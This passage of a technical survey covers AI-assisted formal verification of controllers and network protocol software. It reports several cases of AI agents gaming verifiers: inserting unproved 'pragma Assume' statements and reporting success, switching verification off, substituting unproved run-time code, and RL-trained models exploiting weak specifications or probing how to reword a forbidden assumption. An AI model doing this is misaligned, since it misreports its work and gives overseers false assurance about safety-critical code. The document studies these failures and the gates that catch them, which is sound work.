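A Lyapunov function puts this reasoning in a form a program can check. Its value is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every cycle reduces that value by at least a fixed proportion, the machine settles. With *V* = *x*², an arriving packet reduces *V* to 0.04*V*, while a loss raises it to 1.44*V*, so for random losses the proof has to show that *V* falls on average.

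For a machine with several state variables, *V* is usually a weighted sum of their squares and products. Finding suitable weights can be hard. Checking proposed weights is much easier, so a language model may suggest them.

To account for a delay, the proof treats stored measurements as part of the state. In the last row of the table, each new distance depends on the previous two. Reducing the correction from −*x* to −0.36*x* makes this loop settle despite the delay. For systems that change continuously, engineers use Lyapunov–Krasovskii functionals, which assign a value to the whole recent history. The two common loss models are the Bernoulli model, which treats losses as independent, and the Markov model, which allows for bursts by letting the probability of loss depend on whether the last packet arrived.

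The same method handles errors with a known maximum size. If measurements are rounded to the nearest 0.1, each is off by at most 0.05. In every cycle without a loss, the new distance is 0.2*x* plus an error of up to 0.05. The machine ends up within 0.05 / (1 − 0.2), or 0.0625, of its target. Control engineers call this input-to-state stability, meaning that a bounded disturbance leads to a bounded deviation, which shrinks with the disturbance.

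Settling eventually may not be enough if the machine could hit a wall on the way. Suppose it starts within 2 units of the target and must never be more than 10 away. Let *n* be the number of packets lost since the last one arrived. A barrier certificate for this loop is the condition

|*x*| ≤ 2 × 1.2ⁿ

- It holds at the start, when *n* = 0 and |*x*| is at most 2.
- A loss preserves it, because both sides grow by 20%.
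- If the network never loses more than eight packets in a row, the right side never exceeds 8.6, so the machine stays within its limit of 10.
- An arriving packet then reduces |*x*| to at most a fifth of 8.6, or 1.72. This is below 2, so the condition holds again with *n* = 0.

An SMT solver can check these steps. The guarantee depends on the limit of eight consecutive losses, because a ninth could take the machine to 10.3. If losses are independent, runs of any length are possible, so a random loss model can only give a probability of staying within the limit.

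### A language model as a slow supervisor

The controllers discussed so far are fixed before the machine runs, though a language model may have written them. Du and Chan also survey systems that call a language model while the machine is running. They recommend using the model as a slow supervisor that changes targets, limits or other settings every few seconds or minutes, while a fast inner controller that engineers have proved stable continues to control the machine.

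One such system uses a language model to adjust the controllers of a convoy of trucks. Another uses a language model to propose waypoints for a swarm of drones, which an optimisation program then corrects. The survey finds that guarantees are weakest when the model commands movements directly, as the robot model RT-2 does. It lists LLM4PLC among the systems with proof-level guarantees, because engineers can verify a program before using it. That rating fits the programs that pass, but only about 30% of LLM4PLC's programs passed in the test by Tu and colleagues.

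Du and Chan treat the supervisor as a second networked loop and match its faults to problems that control engineers already know:

| Language model | Counterpart in a networked loop | Method of analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Slow answer | Delay | Lyapunov–Krasovskii functionals |
| Failed call | Lost packet | Bernoulli or Markov loss models |
| Numbers written as tokens | Rounding | Analysis of rounded signals |
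| Plausible but wrong answer | Bounded disturbance | Input-to-state stability |

When a call to the supervisor fails, the inner controller keeps its previous settings. This preserves stability, but the old target may no longer be suitable. For example, if the supervisor sets a tank's inflow and then fails to respond when the outlet closes, the controller will hold the inflow at that setting and the tank can overflow.

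The survey derives a stability result from this comparison. If the inner loop is input-to-state stable and the model's errors are bounded, the whole system stays within a certain distance of its ideal behaviour, and that distance depends on the size of the errors and the time between calls. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", because the two conditions have to be established separately for each system. They found almost no work that establishes them.

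### Whether the model's errors are bounded

The template works well if the supervisor sets only the target. Suppose the inner controller uses *u* = −*x* + 0.8*r*, which brings the example machine to whatever target *r* it receives. If *r* is wrong by at most 3 units, the machine settles within 3 units of where it should be.

The loop can become unstable if the supervisor sets the strength of the correction. With *u* = −*Kx*, each cycle multiplies the distance *x* by 1.2 − *K*, so the loop is stable only for *K* between 0.2 and 2.2. If the right value is 1 and the model picks 2.5, the factor is −1.3 and the machine swings further each cycle. The error in *K* is 1.5, but it changes the command by 1.5*x*, which grows without limit as *x* does. The template rules this out by requiring that an error in a setting change the command by at most a fixed multiple of that error. A setting like *K*,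 called a gain, meets this condition only if *x* is already known to be bounded, yet the survey lists gains among the settings a model might choose.

The survey's probabilistic version of the assumption, that large errors are rare, also gives weak protection over time. If one answer in a thousand is dangerously wrong and the supervisor calls the model once a minute, the machine receives a dangerous setting more than once a day on average. Du and Chan concede that nobody can yet bound these errors reliably, partly because models can sound as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

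One partial remedy, conformal prediction, uses cases with known answers to estimate how uncertain a model is, so that the model can defer to a person when necessary. Its guarantee applies to new cases that resemble the earlier ones, and an emergency may not.

Engineers can instead limit which of the model's outputs take effect. If the inner controller accepts only values of *K* from 0.7 to 1.7, the distance at least halves in every cycle with a measurement, even if the model picks a different value each time. The loop then tolerates slightly fewer losses, 63% instead of 69%. For machines with several state variables, checking that each setting is stable is not enough, because switching between two stable settings can make the loop unstable. Engineers can rule this out by finding a single Lyapunov function that decreases under every permitted setting.

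A safety filter applies the same idea to individual commands. It changes a command as little as necessary to keep the machine in a safe region. A filter designed for a reliable connection can be unsafe on a network that loses packets. Suppose the example machine is at 9, its limit is 10, and the model outputs *u* = 2, which would take it to 12.8. The filter changes *u* to −0.8, and the machine stops at 10. But if the next packet is lost, the machine moves to 12. To keep the machine within its limit through eight losses in a row, the filter has to bring it within 2.3 units of its target, which requires *u* to be about −8.5.

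These limits keep the machine safe, but the model can still make wrong choices within them. In one task from Tu and colleagues, a controller had to use a setpoint of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when a sensor failed. An early version of SemaPLC's program used 2,500 in both cases. A limit that allows both values can't catch this mistake, so the engineer has to prove that the plant is safe at either setpoint in either situation, or add a rule that specifies which setpoint to use in each.

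## Proving protocol and controller software with agent-written proofs

A PLC program repeats one short cycle, so a model checker can often verify it. Software that implements a protocol such as TLS, which secures web traffic, has thousands of lines of code with loops and buffers, and usually requires deductive verification or a proof assistant. Both methods were long too expensive for most software because experts had to write the annotations and proofs by hand, but coding agents can now write them.

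### How an agent works with a verifier

Suppose an agent has to add up the lengths of a message's fragments in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for verification:

```
type Lengths is array (1 .. 100) of Natural range 0 .. 1500;

function Total (Len : Lengths) return Natural is
   Sum : Natural := 0;
begin
   for I in Len'Range loop
      Sum := Sum + Len (I);
   end loop;
   return Sum;
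end Total;
```

SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, turns this function into proof obligations, including one that the result of the addition never exceeds the largest `Natural`, 2,147,483,647. GNATprove can't prove this, even though 100 fragments of at most 1,500 bytes add up to at most 150,000. At the start of each pass through the loop, it assumes nothing about `Sum` except its type, so it has to allow for a value near the maximum.

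The agent has to work out whether a failed obligation comes from a bug or a missing fact. Here a fact is missing, and one line after the addition supplies it:

```
pragma Loop_Invariant (Sum <= 1500 * I);
```

`Sum` is at most 1,500 after the first pass, and each later pass adds at most 1,500. The addition therefore can't overflow, and GNATprove accepts the function.

In larger programs, the agent also writes a contract (a precondition and a postcondition) for each function, so that the verifier can check a function without examining the code of the functions it calls. A proof assistant, by contrast, displays the remaining goals after each step, and the agent then tries another step or proves a lemma first.

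The value of the result depends on which property the agent proved:

| Strength of result | For the fragment example | An error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| No run-time errors | No overflow, no access outside the array, no uninitialised data | The function returns 0 for every message |
| Functional correctness of a unit | The result is the sum of the lengths for every input | The program delivers a message before all its fragments have arrived |
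| Correctness of the protocol | In every run, with any order and loss of packets the network model allows, the receiver delivers only complete messages | The network model or the stated goal is wrong |

Proving functional correctness requires a second description of the unit to compare the code with. In *Foundations for Formally Verified Network Protocol Parsers in Lean 4*, Porto and de Melo verified a parser for MQTT, a messaging protocol common among small connected devices. Their second description was a serialiser, which turns a packet's fields into bytes. They proved that parsing a serialised packet returns the original fields, and that any bytes the parser accepts are exactly what the serialiser would produce from the result. Both statements would still hold if the parser and serialiser both swapped the same two fields, but the program couldn't communicate with other MQTT implementations.

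### Security software in Ada/SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how coding agents wrote and verified a collection of security software at the German company secunet. Philipp switched from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to reduce costs, and noticed no change in quality.

The agents started from standards or plain-language descriptions. They wrote tests, contracts and code, ran GNATprove, and sorted each failed obligation by cause: a real bug, a missing contract, a weak loop invariant, a missing statement about what the code leaves unchanged, or a limit of the prover. They tried simple repairs, such as tighter types, before giving the solvers more time. After each project, the agents added what they had learned to an instruction file for the next one. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code, contracts or proof steps for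 these modules.

The agent used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove a few obligations that were too hard for the SMT solvers, including one about byte positions in a post-quantum algorithm and one about rearranging bits in the AES cipher.

The collection has 77,700 lines of code and 49,280 proof obligations, all proved. These totals include a human-written hash map with 1,800 lines and 5,039 obligations.

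| Part | Lines of code | Obligations | Strongest result | Tested against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | 33,100 | 34,820 | Functional correctness for the hash functions, AES and the key exchange X25519; no run-time errors for the post-quantum algorithms | Official test vectors |
| TLS 1.3 and a Matrix chat client | 15,000 | 3,496 | No run-time errors | OpenSSL, matrix.org |
| IKEv2, which sets up VPN connections | 6,700 | 2,039 | No run-time errors | strongSwan |
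| SSH transport | 3,800 | 1,190 | No run-time errors | OpenSSH |
| Certificate authority | 17,300 | 2,696 | Functional correctness for parsing; no run-time errors for the parts that handle signatures | Unit tests, TLS |
| Hash map (human-written) | 1,800 | 5,039 | Functional correctness | Unit tests |

None of the protocol stacks has a proof that it is correct or secure as a protocol. The TLS client could satisfy all its proof obligations and still accept a forged certificate, because accepting one causes no run-time error. The rows for TLS, IKEv2 and SSH account for a third of the code but only 14% of the obligations. Philipp describes the SSH, IKEv2 and Matrix software as prototypes.

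Philipp estimates, from one comparison, that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less human work than verifying by hand. A junior SPARK developer needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write a version of FrodoKEM, a post-quantum algorithm, and prove it free of run-time errors. Supervising the agent on the same task took about six hours, which gives a factor of 40. Including the time for review and building the instruction file lowers it to about 20. An experienced developer would probably have narrowed the gap, and the comparison doesn't cover functional correctness, which is usually harder to prove. But even a factor of five would make such proofs practical for much more software.

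### Two swapped fields

The SSH software shows how a program can satisfy every obligation and still not work. After two machines have agreed on a secret, each derives several keys from it with a hash function. The agent put two of the inputs in the wrong order:

```
Standard:   key = HASH(K, H, X, session_id)
Agent:      key = HASH(K, X, H, session_id)
```

`K` is the shared secret, `H` is a hash of the key exchange, and `X` is a letter that differs for each key. The error stayed hidden for most of the connection:

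1. The two machines exchanged messages and computed the same `K` and `H`.
2. The server signed `H`, and the signature was valid. The derived keys play no part in this step, so the handshake appeared to succeed.
3. Each side derived its encryption keys. OpenSSH used the standard order, so the keys differed.
4. The first encrypted packet decrypted to nonsense.

GNATprove had proved that the code never reads outside a buffer or overflows a number, but both properties hold for either order. A proof of functional correctness would have caught the error only if its specification had the right order, and the agent wrote the specifications too. Testing the agent's client against a server that used the same code wouldn't have helped, because both sides would have derived the same wrong keys.

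The program doesn't follow the standard, but even a proof that the protocol keeps messages secret might have missed this, since the swapped order isn't obviously less secure. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside the text, so that this kind of mistake would cause a proof obligation to fail.

The FrodoKEM code had a similar error. It packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the algorithm's smallest security level. All the obligations passed, as did the official test vectors for that level. Only the vectors for the larger levels exposed the mistake.

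### Assuming what should be proved

In an early version of another algorithm, ML-KEM, the agent couldn't prove some obligations. It inserted `pragma Assume`, which makes GNATprove accept a statement without proof, and reported success. In the fragment example, the agent could have written this before the addition:

```
pragma Assume (Sum <= 1_000_000);
```

The overflow warning would disappear whether or not the statement was true. Philipp found the assumptions during review and banned this use of the command in the instruction file. The agent stopped using it, but later excluded many parts of the code from verification with a different setting, `SPARK_Mode => Off`. Philipp couldn't forbid that setting because code that handles network sockets needs it, so the instruction file and human review are the only safeguards against its misuse.

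The GNATprove results also apply only to the Ada source code. The unverified compiler could still introduce an error into the machine code.

### Signal, down to the machine code

Verifying the compiled program removes the need to trust the compiler. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

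A Google DeepMind project, described in *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol, without changing its code. These properties include forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes secure again some time after such a theft. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the proofs as the first to connect protocol-level security to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol implementation.

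The work had three parts:

- Researchers and a mix of models translated Signal's security goals into Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification.
- The team wrote a formal description of what each machine instruction does on AArch64, the processor architecture of most phones.
- Agents searched for proofs, which the system accepted only if Lean's core could check them against the approved specifications.

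The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean, most of which nobody has to read because Lean checks each step. The result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and instruction descriptions. Agents picked out 1% of the code for human experts to examine, according to the DeepMind account quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026). The project took four weeks, according to a *Wired* article quoted in the same piece. The researchers found no new vulnerabilities. When they ran the system on older versions of Signal with known vulnerabilities, it identified them and couldn't complete the proof. This is good evidence that the specifications rule out real attacks, at least of the kinds already known.

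The proof covers a small test program that uses libsignal for one-to-one conversations, not the whole library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) reports that the proof also excludes group chats, the phone apps, key generation and leaks through timing or other side channels.

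A similar proof for network software may follow. In *High Voltage*, Galois plans to use language models and Rocq to verify the handshake of WireGuard, a VPN protocol built into the Linux kernel.

### Why liveness needs fairness

The properties above concern what an attacker can learn or what a program computes. Operators also need protocols to make progress, for example by eventually delivering every message. Consider a sender that retransmits a packet until it arrives. The model has three actions:

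```
Send:     possible if no packet is in transit; puts one in transit
Drop:     possible if a packet is in transit; removes it
Deliver:  possible if a packet is in transit; the receiver gets it
```

The packet may never arrive in this model, because nothing forces any action to happen. The system could stop forever after the first `Send`. A fairness assumption excludes such runs. Weak fairness for `Deliver` means that if delivery remains possible without interruption, it eventually happens.

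Weak fairness isn't enough here. In the run `Send`, `Drop`, `Send`, `Drop` and so on, delivery becomes impossible after every drop, so weak fairness never requires `Deliver` to happen. Strong fairness requires `Deliver` to happen eventually if it keeps becoming possible. Together with weak fairness for `Send`, this guarantees that the packet arrives. But strong fairness is an assumption about the network, and it is false if the cable has been cut.

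If the network never drops packets, weak fairness is enough, and the proof follows a standard rule. The verifier checks that, while a packet is in transit, every step either leaves it there or delivers it, `Deliver` is always possible, and taking the `Deliver` step delivers the packet. A real protocol may need a chain of 15 or more such arguments, each showing that one stage leads to the next.

### TLA-Verus

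In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) had agents write proofs like these for thousands of existing TLA+ models from 838 public code repositories. Engineers usually check TLA+ models with TLC, a model checker that can cover only small configurations, such as a cluster of three servers. Strelbytska and colleagues translated the models into Verus, a deductive verifier for the programming language Rust, where one proof can cover clusters of any size.

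They built two translators. TranSpec is an ordinary program that applies fixed rules. One difficulty is that TLA+ has no types and Verus requires them, so TranSpec has to infer whether a variable holds a number, a set or something else. The other translator is a language model whose work a second model reviews. It can handle unusual syntax and add assumptions that the writer of the TLA+ specification left unstated, for instance because they appear only in TLC's settings file. But an added assumption can make the theorem weaker than the writer intended, and deciding which additions are fair remains an open problem.

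| | TranSpec | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Properties attempted | 16,459 | 16,459 |
| Main reason for losses | 10,389 not translated | 2,851 judged unprovable |
| Usable problems | 5,160 | 12,352 |
| Problems given to the prover | 5,160 | 500 |
| Proved | 3,094 (60%) | 492 (98%) |

The two percentages aren't comparable. Strelbytska and colleagues drew the 500 problems from those the prover had already solved in TranSpec's version, so they knew the properties were provable. The 98% shows that the language model's translation rarely turns a provable problem into one the prover can't solve. The 60% was measured on a set that includes false properties, and the system can't reliably tell these from true properties that are too hard for it to prove.

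A proof typically cost about two dollars. Liveness properties were harder to prove than the other three types. When Strelbytska and colleagues gave eleven models 40 of TranSpec's problems, the models succeeded in 58 of 110 attempts at liveness problems, compared with 73 to 76 for each of the other types. The two strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol-pro, solved all 40.

### The acceptance gate

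Verus has commands like `pragma Assume`, so an agent could produce an accepted proof by assuming the result. Strelbytska and colleagues prevent this with software rather than instructions. The agent that writes proofs, a reviewing agent and a set of scripts called the gatekeeper run under separate accounts on the same machine. Only the gatekeeper can add a proof to the accepted version, after three checks:

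1. The problem is unchanged. The agent may add lemmas but not alter the model or the theorem.
2. The proof contains no new command that makes Verus accept a statement without proof.
3. The reviewer, which hasn't seen the first agent's reasoning, approves the proof.

The reviewer also examines claims that a property is false. One such claim concerned Raft, a protocol in which several servers elect a leader and agree on a sequence of commands. The proving agent claimed that the property "no two servers lead in the same election term" was false, and described a ten-step run in which one server votes twice and two leaders emerge.

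The reviewer retraced the run and found that the first step was impossible. The model let a server start an election only if the set of messages equaled one value for the first recipient and a different value for the second. With three or more servers, no set can satisfy both conditions, so the system could never leave its initial state. The agent then proved that there are never two leaders. The proof is valid but vacuous, because no server can become a candidate.

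The double vote was a mistake in the model too, since real Raft doesn't allow it. If someone repaired only the impossible step, the agent's original counterexample might become a real one. The model's own liveness property, that some server eventually becomes leader, fails in every run with three or more servers, so checking it would have exposed the problem at once.

### From the model to the running program

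The TLA-Verus proofs are about models, and nothing guarantees that a translated model matches its TLA+ original or that any running program follows it. *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean* (Crichton, 2026) uses the same protocol, Raft, to illustrate that a TLA+ model can be correct while a Rust implementation of it is wrong. Verus can in principle close this gap because the model, the program and the proofs can all be written in it.

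Human researchers had already done this for controllers in Kubernetes, a system that runs software on clusters of machines. A Kubernetes controller repeatedly compares the state a user has requested, such as three copies of a database, with the actual state, and tries to correct any difference. Suppose a controller records that it has created a disk before creating it, then crashes between the two steps. After restarting, it reads the record and waits forever for a disk that doesn't exist. The controller never does anything forbidden, so the fault violates only a liveness property.

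Xudong Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a framework called *Anvil*, which has no connection with Vulcan's policy language of the same name. They used it to prove that if the user's request stops changing, the cluster eventually matches it and continues to match it:

```
always(request = d)  implies  eventually(always(state matches d))
```

The model specifies the controller's next action in each situation, and a contract requires the Rust function that chooses the action to return the same one. Verus checks that the function satisfies this contract for every input, so the liveness proof for the model also applies to the program. Strelbytska and colleagues took their encoding of temporal logic from this framework but left the connection to code for later work.

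The controller proofs need fairness assumptions too, for example that crashes eventually stop and that Kubernetes eventually responds to requests. They also rely on a hand-written model of the rest of Kubernetes. If the real system responds in a way the model excludes, the guarantee no longer applies.

Existing programs rarely have a structure that makes such a proof easy. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes a weaker connection for two widely used Raft libraries, one from etcd, where Kubernetes stores its state, and one from HashiCorp. The Raft algorithm has been proved correct, but Antithesis, which sells a testing service, had found bugs in every major implementation it tested. The bugs arise because developers change the algorithm for speed or add features that the original proofs don't cover.

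Claude Fable 5.2 read the code of both libraries and wrote TLA+ models of their behavior, including those added features. People chose which features to include and reviewed the safety properties. Antithesis then used trace validation to compare the models with recorded runs of the libraries. Mismatches, model checking and failed proof attempts each revealed bugs in the code or gaps in the models. After correcting these, the team proved the main safety properties for both designs, including that each term has at most one leader and that no two servers carry out different commands at the same position in the sequence.

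Here the proof covers every run of the model, but only tests connect the model to the code, so the code could still depart from the model in a run that the tests never produced. Antithesis chose this method because the tools for verifying machine code, including AlphaProof Code, handle only single-threaded programs, and Raft servers do many things at once.

### Compiling firewall rules

Some network software translates one language into another. The Linux firewall tool nftables, for example, compiles an administrator's rules into instructions that the kernel runs for each packet. Proving that the rules meet a requirement is of little use if the compiler changes their meaning. Suppose the rules drop packets to ports below 1024, but a faulty compiler produces code that reads the two bytes of the port number in the wrong order. The firewall then reads port 443 as 47,873 and lets the packet through.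 It reads port 8192 as 32 and drops a packet it should have allowed.

A correctness proof for such a compiler would show that for every set of rules and every packet, the compiled instructions reach the same decision as the rules, a property compiler researchers call semantic preservation. The proof requires a formal definition of each language's meaning, and a mistake in either definition, such as the wrong byte order, would carry over into the proof. The proof would not cover the program that reads the administrator's text or the part of the kernel that runs the instructions, which would need separate verification.

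Agents can already write proofs of this kind. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler*, Paraskevopoulou had Claude Code prove semantic preservation for one stage of CertiRocq, a compiler for the language of the proof assistant Rocq. Paraskevopoulou guided the agent but wrote none of the proof. The agent used as a template the proof of a closely related stage, which had taken experts several months. A first proof about a firewall compiler would have no such template.

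### Choosing the theorem for TCP's timer

People still have to decide what is worth proving. TCP resends a packet if no acknowledgement arrives before a timer runs out. It sets the timer from measured round-trip times, using a running average and a running estimate of how much they vary:

```
variation = 3/4 * variation + 1/4 * |average - sample|
average   = 7/8 * average   + 1/8 * sample
timer     = average + 4 * variation
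```

An agent could prove that a program computes these formulas without overflow, or that its result matches them exactly. Neither proof would show whether the formulas work well. If every round trip takes 100 milliseconds, the estimated variation shrinks by a quarter with each sample. Starting from 50 milliseconds, it falls to 0.16 milliseconds after 20 samples, and the timer falls to 100.6 milliseconds. If the next acknowledgement takes 105 milliseconds, it arrives after the timer expires, and TCP resends a packet that was never lost. This can happen again after every period of steady delay, even if the delay always stays between 100 and 105 milliseconds. The TCP standard recommends a minimum of one second for the timer, which prevents these needless resends on most paths.

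In *A Formal Analysis of Karn's Algorithm* (2023), von Hippel, McMillan and colleagues studied the algorithm's round-trip time samples. After a retransmission, the sender can't tell which copy of the packet an acknowledgement belongs to, so Karn's algorithm discards ambiguous measurements. The researchers proved that every remaining sample is the true round-trip time of some packet, but that it isn't always possible to determine which one. They also analysed the timer formulas and checked all their proofs with Ivy and ACL2. An agent could probably write such proofs today, but only after someone has asked what a sample measures.

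## Examining a proof before accepting the code

When an AI system delivers code with a proof, the recipient can rerun the verifier. If the verifier accepts the proof, the code meets the specification in the delivered file, as long as the proof's assumptions are true and the tools work correctly. The recipient still has to check whether that specification is the one they asked for, whether useless code could also meet it, what the proof assumes, and which software the proof relies on.

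Suppose an operator asks for a function that finds routes between two routers and never sends traffic in a loop. An agent returns this Dafny code, and the verifier accepts it:

```
method Route(net: Network, s: Router, t: Router) returns (paths: set<Path>)
  requires s != t
  ensures  forall p :: p in paths ==> LoopFree(p)
{
  paths := {};
}
```

The function returns no paths, so none of the paths it returns has a loop. In a real network it would stop all traffic.

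### Comparing the statement with the request

The recipient should keep a separate copy of the specification and compare the delivered one with it. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this automatically for every program a model submits during training. The check compares parsed clauses instead of text, so the model may reformat or reorder them. It fails if the model weakens or drops a postcondition, adds a precondition, narrows a type or removes a termination requirement. Extra assertions inside the function body are allowed because they belong to the proof.

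A specification's meaning can also change without any edit to its own lines, because it uses terms defined elsewhere in the file. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) guards against this in a benchmark of 43 software repositories in Lean. Before checking a submission, the benchmark copies only the parts the agent was allowed to edit into a clean copy of the project, which restores all the original definitions. It also screens any declarations the agent added.

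| Kind of change | Effect on the routing function | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker requirement | It may return looping paths | Compare the parsed specification |
| Narrower inputs | It has to work only when no link has failed | Compare the preconditions too |
| Redefined term | `LoopFree` is true of every path | Restore the original definitions |
| New meaning for a basic symbol | Every path counts as cheaper than every other | Screen new declarations that override standard ones |
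| Different program at run time | The proof concerns code that never runs | Forbid such substitutions in submitted code |

Ye and colleagues found the substitution in the last row in a submission for a shortest-path library. For the proof, the agent had defined the function as whatever answer is optimal under the specification, and had attached an ordinary algorithm to run in its place. The program gave the same results as the reference code on 20,440 generated networks, so testing would not have exposed the problem. The program may well have been correct, but the proof gave no evidence that it was.

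Sometimes the proof is explicitly about a separate model of the code. In an experiment by Ma and colleagues, agents had to fix an issue in a Python project and also write and prove a small program that captured the required behaviour. At best, 88.1% of attempts on held-out issues included a verified program, but only 72.5% produced a fix that passed the project's hidden tests.

Even an unchanged formal statement may misrepresent the original request. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) had models translate programming tasks and their tests into Lean and prove that the two conflicted. A manual audit found 52 of 60 such proofs faithful to the originals.

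### Looking for useless code that passes

The operator can repair the routing specification with two more requirements:

```
  ensures forall p :: p in paths ==> Connects(net, p, s, t)
  ensures Reachable(net, s, t) ==> paths != {}
```

`Connects` means that the path starts at `s`, ends at `t` and uses only working links. `Reachable` means that at least one such path exists. The last line therefore rules out the empty answer whenever such a path exists.

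A more systematic way to find such gaps is to break working code on purpose. Suppose the agent has now written a function that returns a shortest path. The recipient changes one part of it, or replaces the whole body, and checks the result against the same specification. The table shows which broken variants meet three versions of the specification:

| Variant | Loop-free paths only | Also at least one path, if one exists | Also every path connects `s` to `t` |
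|---|---|---|---|
| Returns no paths | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Returns a path that never leaves `s` | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Returns a direct hop to `t`, whether or not the link exists | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Returns the longest loop-free path | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

The longest path passes because nobody asked for a short one. The operator can add that requirement or decide that path length doesn't matter.

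Amaral (2025) automated this method in *MutDafny* with 40 kinds of change and applied it to 794 Dafny programs. Manual inspection of some of the variants that still verified revealed five weak specifications, about one per 241 lines of code. A variant that fails verification is weaker evidence about the specification, because its results may still satisfy the specification and the failure may come only from loop invariants that no longer fit the changed code.

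Some variants verify because the change doesn't affect the results. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) filters these out by running the original and the variant on the same inputs and keeping only variants whose outputs differ. One function in the study calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its specification requires only that the result not be negative. A variant that always returns 0 therefore verifies, although the original returns 462 for one of the ladders.

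This function's specification was labelled strong in its benchmark. A language model assigned the strong labels in the benchmark's single-method files, and 70.2% of the specifications with that label turned out to be weak. People make this mistake too. In another benchmark, human annotators labelled 218 specifications and called 19 weak ones strong.

Carefully verified systems have had such gaps too. IronFleet, a distributed system written in Dafny, carries out each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require this. Silva and colleagues report that other researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests, and the system still passed verification.

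DafnyCert can also prove that a specification is strong, which here means that it allows only one output for each input. Dafny verifies a short program that calls the function twice with the same input and claims that the results are equal. It knows only the function's contract, so it has to consider every pair of results the contract allows. If *P* is the precondition and *Q* the postcondition, the claim is

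*P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*, *y*₁) and *Q*(*x*, *y*₂) implies *y*₁ = *y*₂

This standard is too strict for many routing functions. If two paths tie for shortest, either may be acceptable, so a good specification can fail the test. The operator could require the function to return all the shortest paths or add a rule for breaking ties. Otherwise, a person has to decide whether the differing outputs are both acceptable.

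One can also test a specification without changing any code, by giving it wrong outputs to see whether it rejects them. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to train models that write specifications for existing programs. One of its examples is a function that returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. For the array 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the right output is 5, and the wrong outputs are 3, 14 and 100. For the empty array, the wrong output is 99.

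A specification that only requires the result to be at least as large as every element of a non-empty array rejects just the 3. Requiring the result to be an element of the array also excludes 14 and 100, and a separate clause for empty arrays excludes 99. In a few minutes, an operator could write similar wrong answers for a network of three routers. SpecRL treats the existing code's output as correct, so an operator checking new code should instead work out the right answers from the requirement.

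### How training exploits a weak specification

Training a model with a verifier rewards any code that the verifier accepts, and useless code is often the easiest to produce. In May 2026, Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, described training a model with seven billion parameters to write Dafny code for given specifications. Verified code earned the full reward, and code that only compiled earned part of it. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 at its peak. But the programs had become short and repetitive, and a closer look at five tasks revealed three patterns:

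| Weakness | Example | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial specification | The result must not be negative | Return 0 |
| Leaked solution | The specification includes a function that computes the answer | Call that function |
| Reward for compiling | Unproved code earns part of the reward | Write templates that compile |

Five tasks are too few to show how common each pattern is. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger benchmark for faithfulness, leakage and difficulty, and 1,149 met the standard. Of the 677 tasks from the source used in the first run, 196 met it. Some tasks failed only because they were too easy, so the failure rates overstate the share with a weak or leaky specification.

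A new training run on the filtered tasks ended with an average held-out reward of 0.097, compared with 0.539 at the end of the first run. The filtered tasks were harder, which explains part of the difference. Tan concludes that the verifier had worked correctly in the first run and that the specifications were at fault.

A leaked solution is less dangerous to an operator than a trivial specification. If the specification of `Route` contains a function that computes shortest paths, code that calls that function is correct whenever the function is. The reviewer then has to check the function as carefully as any other code.

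SpecRL guards against such shortcuts through its reward. A model gets no reward if it adds an unproved assumption, changes the program, or writes a postcondition that is always true or a precondition that no input can meet. Otherwise, half of the maximum reward depends on the share of wrong outputs the specification rejects.

On one benchmark, a seven-billion-parameter model's specifications rejected 24% of wrong outputs after this training, up from 18%. The training nearly doubled the share of programs that verified, to 10.4%. Huang and colleagues also trained a smaller model without requiring a specification to verify before it could earn points for rejecting wrong outputs. Its specifications then rejected more wrong outputs than before training but verified less often.

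Ma and colleagues score cheating lower than an honest attempt. A complete proof of the original specification earns 2 to 3 points, and a partial proof earns 0 to 1. A proof of an altered specification earns at most 0. A proof that relies on a forbidden assumption earns −2 or less, below the −1.5 for submitting nothing. By the end of training, their largest model failed these checks in at most 0.4% of its submissions when writing code.

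### What the proof assumes

During that training, one task had a specification that no program could meet. The model inserted an unproved assumption, and the verifier reported that every obligation held. A separate check rejected the submission, and the model then considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass. Like the acceptance gate in TLA-Verus, that check searches for known constructs, so it can miss constructs that are not on its list.

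Lean offers a more reliable check because it can list every axiom that a finished proof depends on. Vero accepts only Lean's three standard axioms unless a curator approves more, and it rejected 368 results under this rule. The most common reason was that an agent had used Lean's compiler to evaluate a large finite calculation that Lean's trusted core should have checked. In Ye and colleagues' example, the statement was true, but accepting the proof would have required trusting the compiler as well as the core.

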